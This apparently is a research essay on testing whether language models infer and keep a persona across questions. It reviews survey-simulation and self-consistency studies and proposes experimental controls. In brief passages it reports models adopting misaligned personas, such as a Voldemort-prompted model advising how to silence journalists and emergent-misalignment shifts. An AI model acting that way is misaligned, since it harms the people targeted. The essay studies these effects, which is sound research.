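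In 1992, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed instead that people carry around a mixture of considerations, often conflicting ones, and answer by averaging whichever come to mind at the time. This explains why answers change between interviews. It also explains why an earlier question can affect the answer to a later one, since it brings some considerations to mind and not others.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of people. For the first kind, 70% of the considerations they might think of favor caution, and for the second, 30% do. If everyone answers from the first consideration that comes to mind, answers to two questions correlate at 0.16. If they think of three and go with the majority, the first kind gives a cautious answer 78% of the time and the second 22%. Thinking longer therefore doubles the correlation to 0.32 without any change in people's character.

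So a model that imitated people well might show correlations of only 0.1 or 0.2 between opinions on different subjects, even if it kept one persona throughout. Detecting a correlation of 0.16 between a single pair of questions takes about 300 runs, by the approximation given earlier. A very high correlation across subjects would be a little suspicious, because few people's opinions are so closely linked.

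### Simulated people who agree with themselves too much

Bang and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 26B and GPT-6.1 Sol the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys, then compared the simulated answers with the real ones. Correlations between opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong in the simulated answers. Party membership also explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones.

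GPT-6.1 Sol had the most extreme figures. The researchers could not read its probabilities, so they had it answer all of a respondent's questions in one call, where its earlier answers could influence later ones. For the other two models, they read the probabilities for each question. GPT-6.1 Sol's more extreme figures are consistent with self-conditioning, but it is also a different and more capable model, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

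Bang and colleagues cite other recent studies with similar results. Shi and Haupt (*The collapse of heterogeneity in silicon philosophers*, 2026) found that simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were too strongly correlated, and that further training on preferred answers only partly helped. Chidichimo and colleagues (*Artificial Societies Benchmark*, 2026) found that models answered too consistently. Williams and colleagues (*Beyond marginal distributions*, 2026) reported that neither describing a persona nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey, though this doesn't necessarily mean that the models' correlations were too high.

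Making the answers more random lowers the correlations only by making the simulated people less consistent than real ones. Bang and colleagues raised the temperature, told the models that real people hold mixed views, or gave each respondent a life story. With Qwen, some of these changes brought the correlations close to human levels. But two answers from the same adjusted persona fell on opposite sides in 15% to 18% of cases, while real people who answered the same questions again ten days later switched sides only 8.1% of the time.

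Giving each simulated person lasting quirks, such as being more conservative on climate than most people who share their politics, worked better. With these quirks and a setting that made answers less random, Qwen's correlations between unrelated issues were only about 10% higher than people's, and its respondents switched sides 7.4% of the time. A correlation of the right size can therefore come from a persona whose views are stable but don't all match its politics, or from one whose views follow its politics rigidly but whose answers vary at random. A researcher has to ask the same persona the same questions again to tell which it is.

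Matching human correlations doesn't require a character either. *Plausible but Not Valid* scored 37 models on how well they reproduced the answers of 100 Lithuanian employees, combining correlations, reliability and several other measures. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82. The copula is a statistical method that reproduces the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between questions, without processing language or representing what the questions mean.

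### Could similar wording be enough?

One answer can also suggest another simply because the questions overlap in meaning. If someone says they trust self-driving cars, anyone who understands English can guess whether they would feel safe in one, without a theory of personality. In 2014, Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues proposed that much of the structure in human survey answers comes from such overlaps. On a leadership questionnaire, similarity in wording explained between 60% and 86% of the variance.

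Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested whether language models do better than this. They used two surveys, one about automated cars (500 people) and one about light electric vehicles (426 people). They gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers and had the models fill in the rest.

The researchers compared them with a much simpler method based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. The method writes out every possible answer as a full sentence and picks the one closest in meaning to a sentence the person has already endorsed. The researchers ran it with embeddings from Google's Gemini and from an older system, SBERT.

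The language models usually predicted people's answers better than the simple method did. They always did so on the car survey. On the electric-vehicle survey their advantage was smaller, and it disappeared when 20% of the answers were known, about four per person. The table shows how closely the completed surveys matched the human pattern of covariances when 20% of the answers were known. A value of 1 means an identical pattern.

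| Method | Automated cars | Light electric vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Gemini embeddings | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| SBERT embeddings | 0.71 | 0.91 |

On the second survey, matching sentences by meaning reproduced the pattern at least as well as any of the language models did. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl point out that the data from the first survey, on cars, are public and the others are not, so that survey, or others like it, may have been in the models' training data. Without such training data, and with few answers to work from, the models may have relied on the wording.

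Shared wording is a serious problem for a persona test whose questions all contrast something "safe" with something "risky", because a model could link the answers through those words without any notion of a cautious person. Hsu and colleagues checked for a similar problem inside their models. They compared the directions that represented traits such as loneliness and empathy in the models' internal states. In Qwen 14B Instruct, the similarities between these directions matched the correlations between the traits in humans at 0.66. Allowing for similar wording lowered this kind of match by less than 0.03 in every model.

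That is reassuring about the directions, but it doesn't show that the models used them to answer. The version of Qwen 14B without instruction training also exaggerated the human correlations, with an uncorrected slope of 1.28, even though its directions matched those correlations at only 0.13.

Wording explains much less in the other two experiments, because a sentence about teaspoons doesn't resemble medical advice and a taste in music doesn't resemble a view on gender roles. I therefore think these experiments are better evidence that models infer characters than any questionnaire study, even though the questionnaires look more like a persona test.

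### Playing a character and having one

In all of these experiments, the researchers, not the model, chose the character. Hsu and colleagues described a student and asked for that student's answers. Berczi and colleagues wrote Hitler's answers into the conversation. Radmard selected from answers that a model had given under instructions. A model could work out who these people are and what they would say next without becoming like them, as a good reader could.

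In the comments on *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a reader who had tried something similar, with the facts listed in a single message, reported that Llama 3.3 70B often referred to "the individual in question" and wrote that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile. One of the researchers agreed that personas induced by examples are "largely role-play". In an ordinary persona test, a model may likewise infer after nine questions about risk that the user is building a profile and wants it to be consistent.

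Sturgeon and colleagues looked for signs that a model was doing more than role-play. They trained a probe, a simple classifier of the model's internal state, to distinguish true statements from false ones. They then tested it on false claims that a historical figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also had the model assert such claims and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

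Describing the figure in a prompt or listing facts about him changed what Llama 3.3 70B said, but hardly changed the probe's truth rating for the claims. Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the rating by only 0.05, and the model defended the claims 14% of the time. Training it more thoroughly, first on a written account of the character and then on the character's reflections about itself, raised the rating by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. The largest shift, 0.28, came from emergent misalignment, on false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. The researchers acknowledge that their probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds in context rather than to belief. Still, a model can evidently give the same answers in character after very different internal changes.

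A model can also claim to be someone without acting on that person's values. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues used four methods to make GPT-4.1 answer as Voldemort, including facts in the context, fine-tuning and a two-sentence system prompt. With every method, it introduced itself as Voldemort. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with facts in the context refused to help, while the version with the system prompt gave advice. Asking a model who it is at the end of a persona test would therefore reveal little about what had shaped its answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, largely kept its usual identity. With a Voldemort system prompt, it scored 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how firmly a model stays in character, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B.

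Role-play can still count as persona commitment. If a model plays the same cautious adviser from the first question to the last, one persona has governed the run, whatever the model represents as true. The experiments show that models can infer a character from a conversation, but they don't test whether a model will do so when nobody describes a character and the only clues are the answers the model happened to give about savings and jobs, which is what a persona test needs to establish.

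We also don't know what we should expect to find if it did. We know roughly what Hitler or a lonely student would say next, but the default assistant has no real-life counterpart. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) concludes that the Assistant is an amalgam of many character types, so it might be cautious about money but bold about travel. Even a persona that developers create deliberately can be uneven, and *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) questions how consistent the misaligned character is.

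Contrary answers also affect trained personas differently from inferred ones. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then filled its context with answers from an ordinary AI assistant, somewhat as the CAPE study had done with neutral answers. These answers undid 68% of the loss in alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. A persona this firm is closer to the model's own than one picked up from a few lines of text, but a persona test would not detect it because it would hardly vary between runs.

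## Which controls would separate a persona from its imitators?

Personas, copying, anchoring and coherence pressure can all make a model's answers correlate in an ordinary conversation. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change what the model reads before it answers and see which changes affect the correlation. Researchers have tried most of the necessary changes separately, though usually with factual questions.

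### Three baselines

Besides the answers from fresh contexts and the ordinary test, the researcher needs a third version of the conversation that keeps the questions but replaces every answer with the same fixed text.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced the model's earlier replies in real conversations with the placeholder "Response provided". They also tried keeping only the latest exchange, shortening each reply to one sentence, and deleting the whole history. Four models often answered as well with the one-sentence summaries as with the full history. Keeping the full replies sometimes made later answers worse. In one conversation, the model copied a setting from an earlier program into a later one, where it caused a bug.

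For a model without private reasoning, the correlation in the third version must be zero, as shown earlier, so this version checks the software more than the model. Comparing the average answers in this version with those from fresh contexts also shows how much the earlier questions alone affect the answers.

The placeholder could have an effect of its own, for example by shortening the conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* by replacing models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" in 264 conversations. The single word raised the final score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating it to match the length of the original reply raised the score by 0.068, so length hardly mattered there.

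Another useful check is a neutral exchange, which shows how merely having said something earlier affects the model's answers. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, one model answered 41 of 46 factual questions correctly in a fresh context, 42 after a neutral exchange, and 32 when the context contained only the original question and its own correct answer. The drop to 32 may be chance, since it wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and two other models did slightly better after seeing their correct answers.

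### Why unchanged answers tell us nothing

Pasting a model's answers from one run into a new conversation can't separate a persona from copying or anchoring if the visible text contains everything the model has to go on. The new conversation then puts the model in the same state as the old one, so it gives the next answer with the same probabilities, whichever of the three produces them. Swapping the complete histories of two runs doesn't help either, because the next answer follows whichever history the model is given.

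Unchanged histories are still useful for measuring noise. Li and colleagues edited one earlier reply at a time in conversations that had ended badly. Some of these conversations would have gone better on a second attempt anyway, so for 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B the researchers also regenerated the later replies without editing anything. Editing a reply raised the score by 0.085 more than regeneration alone did. They also repeated 60 of their most influential edits across several models. Even at temperature zero, only 43 had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) in all three runs.

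If the model's reasoning stays in the context, pasting only the visible answers changes that context by leaving the reasoning out. Otherwise, the researcher has to change what the answers say.

### The same letters, a different character

The most informative comparison is between answers that fit one persona and answers that don't, with the same answer letters in both. For example, a test could use eight yes-or-no questions about risk, where the cautious answer is yes for four and no for the other four.

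In a coherent cautious set, the answers are yes to the first four questions and no to the other four, and a coherent bold set is the reverse. A scrambled set has two yeses and two noes in each group of four. All three kinds contain four yeses and four noes, but a scrambled set has four cautious answers and four bold ones. There are 36 scrambled sets, and the researcher should use many of them, because any one might happen to suggest a particular character, such as someone who is careful with money but reckless on holiday.

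The researcher pastes one set into the conversation as the model's own answers, then asks a target question on a different subject. The table gives an invented example. In fresh contexts, the model answers yes to the target question 50% of the time, and yes is the cautious answer. The persona column assumes two equally likely personas, one that gives the cautious answer 80% of the time and one that gives it 20%. The copying column uses the two-ball Pólya urn, in which the chance of a yes follows the share of yeses so far.

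| Pasted answers | Yeses | Cautious answers | Target yes, persona inference | Target yes, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% | 50% |
| Coherent, cautious | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 80% | 50% |
| Coherent, bold | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 20% | 50% |
| Scrambled | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 50% |
| Scrambled, mostly yes | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 70% |
| Scrambled, mostly no | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 30% |

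The target answer follows the number of cautious answers if the model infers a persona, and the number of yeses if it copies earlier answers. The false history in the CAPE study changed the letter and the opinion together.

A real model may well do both. The researcher can estimate the two effects with a logistic regression:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × s × (C − B) + c × (Y − N)

P is the probability of a yes on the target. C and B are the numbers of cautious and bold answers in the pasted set, and Y and N are the numbers of yeses and noes. The sign s is 1 if the cautious answer to the target is yes and −1 if it is no. In the example, persona inference gives b ≈ 0.17 and c = 0, while copying gives b = 0 and c ≈ 0.21. A model with both effects would say yes to the target about 90% of the time after eight cautious answers, six of them yeses.

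Half the sets of each kind should end in yes. Otherwise, a model that repeats only its latest answer could produce a difference between the kinds. Scrambled sets may also read as odd text, which could make the model's next answer less certain for reasons unrelated to character. The cautious and bold sets are equally coherent, so the difference between them is the safer measure of b.

### Whose answers are they?

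A researcher can paste in the same questions and answers but tell the model that another person gave the answers. Another person's answers are not evidence about the model's character in the way its own are, so a persona effect should shrink, but a tendency to repeat nearby answer letters should remain.

The closest published experiment is by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered, or that this answer was hidden, and asked for a final choice. They either left Gemma's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it wasn't.

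The difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model. Gemma then chose a different answer 33.2% of the time when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it wasn't. Gemma could still have copied the visible letter, so the attribution must have mattered.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested for copying with a very easy task, choosing the even number from a pair. When they replaced Gemma's correct first answer with the wrong one, it abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left the correct answer in place. They consider this strong evidence against copying. The result rules out blind copying, but a model might copy only when it is unsure, and a persona test uses questions on which the model is divided.

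*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran et al., 2026) changed even less of the text. After seven models had answered factual questions correctly, the researchers showed them an argument for a wrong option. Some prompts added that the model had written the argument in an earlier session. That claim raised the average rate at which models gave up their correct answers from 48.7% to 55.7%. The increase was 18.7 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B but only 0.9 for Gemma 4 26B, so the effect of attribution in a persona test may also vary widely between models.

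Their method is worth copying. Moving the answers from the model's turns to the user's message changes their position and formatting as well as the speaker. It is better to put the whole list in the user's message in both versions and change only the sentence that says who gave the answers.

A related control is to have the user dictate the answers. If the user tells the model to answer A, that answer is little evidence of the model's character, but a model that copies letters can still copy it. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison using essays. GPT-4o's attitude to Vladimir Putin moved toward whichever essay it had written, positive or negative, and moved much further when the prompt gave it an apparent choice of which to write. Copying from the essay alone wouldn't explain why the choice mattered.

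### Do models accept answers they never gave?

If a model treats the pasted answers as someone else's, it may not infer a persona for itself from them. The target would then stay at 50% after every set, even if the model normally infers a persona from its own answers.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. The researchers kept only questions on which a model chose the same option in all seven wordings. In one version, they inserted an earlier reply that favored the other option and asked for a final answer. In 28% of these cases, Claude Opus 4.5 both went back to its usual choice and failed to identify the earlier reply as not its own when asked afterwards.

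When another model rewrote the inserted text, changing its style, the odds that Opus 4.5 would call it foreign rose almost fivefold, and the odds for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose more than twentyfold. The change in style made little difference to whether models returned to their usual choice, which depended on whether the text's content went against their preference.

So the pasted answers should be ones the model could easily have given, in its own words. If the model answers yes to a question half the time, the researcher can sample it until it has given both answers, then paste those in. Bare answers such as "Yes" avoid the problem of style.

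Bare answers may also be easier to swap. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 models choose the better of two replies, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. A control used the same wording to make a true statement. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

When the first answer was a label without reasons, acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four models. In DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models also accepted the statement more often when their first preference was weak. Wu left the true answer in the context, where a model could check it. If a researcher edits the answer itself, the model has nothing to check against, so a swap on a divided question should be even harder to notice.

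The researcher should still measure how often models detect that they didn't write the pasted answers. After recording the target answer, the researcher can ask the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether it wrote the earlier answers. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) secretly replaces a word throughout a model's reply. It scores several reactions separately, including whether the model comments on the odd word and whether it still answers the question correctly. A persona test should also record remarks about the pasted answers separately from the target answer, since a model can comment on the pasted answers without changing its target answer, or change its target answer without commenting.

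### Changing the order and the format

With pasted answers, the researcher can reorder the questions without changing what the model has said. The same eight questions and answers should suggest the same persona in any order. If the model's answer to the target question shifts when the new order ends on a no instead of a yes, the model is probably copying or anchoring on the last answer.

Li and colleagues also flipped one answer at a time. If a model infers a persona from its earlier answers, each answer's effect should depend on how much it reveals about caution, wherever it appears. Of these single edits, 57.6% made no difference to the final score, 31.5% improved it and 10.8% lowered it. An edit's effect was almost unrelated to its distance from the final request, so the models weren't just reacting to their most recent words.

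To change the format, the researcher can rewrite the pasted answers as short statements, such as "I'd keep the money in savings", or ask for a rating from 1 to 5 on the target. Either change rules out copying a letter, but a persona should still affect the answers. To check that both formats measure the same trait, the researcher can assign a cautious or bold character in the system prompt and see whether the answers change in both.

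### What each explanation predicts

The table brings these conditions together. The anchoring column assumes that the pull is strongest between similar questions, and every column assumes that the model keeps no private reasoning.

| Condition | Persona inference | Copying | Anchoring | Coherence pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh contexts | No correlation | No correlation | No correlation | No correlation |
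| Full history | Correlation | Correlation | Correlation | Correlation |
| Answers replaced by fixed text | No correlation | No correlation | No correlation | No correlation |
| Cautious set compared with bold set, same letters | Target moves | No change | Target moves if the subject is similar | Target moves if the link is obvious |
| More yeses, same number of cautious answers | No change | Target moves | Little change | Little change |
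| Same answers in a new order | Little change | Target follows the latest letters | Target follows the first or latest verdict | Little change |
| New answer format | Effect remains | Effect disappears | Effect weakens | Effect remains |
| Answers attributed to someone else | Effect shrinks | Effect remains | Effect mostly remains | Effect disappears |
| User dictates the answers | Effect shrinks | Effect remains | Effect remains | Effect shrinks |
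| Target on a new subject | Effect remains | Effect remains | Effect disappears | Effect weakens |

Most studies of consistency cover only the first three rows, which can't separate the explanations. Even the later rows give only rough expectations. For example, a list of someone else's cautious answers might make a model's own answers more cautious by suggesting that the conversation is about being careful.

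### Choosing the questions and reading the answers

Where a model's probabilities are available, the researcher should read the probability of a yes on the target before sampling an answer. The researcher can then see a change from 50% to 55% in one reading. Detecting that change reliably from sampled answers would take about 1,560 answers after each kind of set. A change from 50% to 80% would take only about 36.

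The model will give some probability to replies other than yes and no, so the researcher should divide the probability of yes by the total probability of yes and no, and report that total separately. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of yes depends on that reasoning, so the researcher has to sample the reasoning many times and average the results.

Half of the target questions should also have "no" as their cautious answer. In one of Shkolnikov's experiments on deception, the same change to the prompt moved Gemma's preference by 59 percentage points with positively worded questions and by 8 points with negatively worded ones.

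The researcher should decide in advance which sets of pasted answers go with which targets and which way each target should move. With eight subjects, there are 56 ways to pair pasted answers from one subject with a target from another. About three of these pairings would pass a test at the 5% level by chance, and it is easy to invent a character afterwards who would explain them.

The researcher might instead want to discover which answers go together in this model, since its personas may not match our idea of a cautious person. The researcher can use half of the ordinary runs to choose the sets, then fix the predictions before looking at the other half. The sets still need equal numbers of yeses, because copying may have produced the pattern.

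The target question should also come from a subject that the pasted answers don't cover. If they concern money and jobs, the target could be about medicine or mountains, and it should avoid words like "safe" and "risky" that appear in the earlier questions. Each subject takes a turn as the target. With six questions on each of eight subjects, and ten cautious, ten bold and ten scrambled sets of answers for each question, the experiment needs 1,440 readings. These readings aren't all independent, because results for questions on the same subject tend to be correlated, so the researcher should resample whole subjects when calculating the uncertainty.

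### What would remain uncertain

Coherence pressure is the hardest explanation to exclude. Pressure to avoid contradicting an earlier statement about savings should fade when the subject changes. But a model may also tend to sound like one consistent speaker on every subject. After answering cautiously about savings, it would then answer cautiously about mountains, just as a model that had inferred a cautious persona would. I doubt that any experiment on the answers alone could fully distinguish these two explanations, though the difference may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the next answer.

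A model could also pass by recognizing cautious answers on any subject and giving another with a probability that matches their share so far. This is a Pólya urn with cautious and bold balls instead of yes and no balls, and it would respond to the coherent sets regardless of their letters. To test whether the character involves more than this one count, the researcher would need targets about other traits, or questions as unrelated to caution as Radmard's nonsense questions were to ethics.

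If no set of answers affects the target, the model may not infer personas from its answers, or it may have one persona too fixed for eight contrary answers to change, as in the model trained longest on facts about Hitler.

Pasted sets are also more uniform than ordinary conversations. A persona that chooses the cautious option 80% of the time gives eight cautious answers in a row in only about 17% of runs. The researcher should therefore include less uniform sets, such as six cautious answers and two bold ones. The researcher can then use the estimates of b and c to predict the correlation in unedited runs. If the predicted correlation is 0.1 and the ordinary test finds 0.4, most of the correlation has some other source. Setting b to zero in the same calculation shows how much correlation copying alone would produce.

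The design can't always show when a persona began. If a model keeps its reasoning, the researcher can swap the visible answers and leave the reasoning in place. If the target answer still follows the original answers, that would show that the reasoning carries something from one question to the next. It could be a persona the model chose before the first question, one it inferred after the third, or a plain list of its answers. Reading the reasoning, where the provider allows it, might show which. A researcher who has only a table of unedited answers still can't tell a persona drawn at the start from one inferred along the way, because of the urn equivalence.
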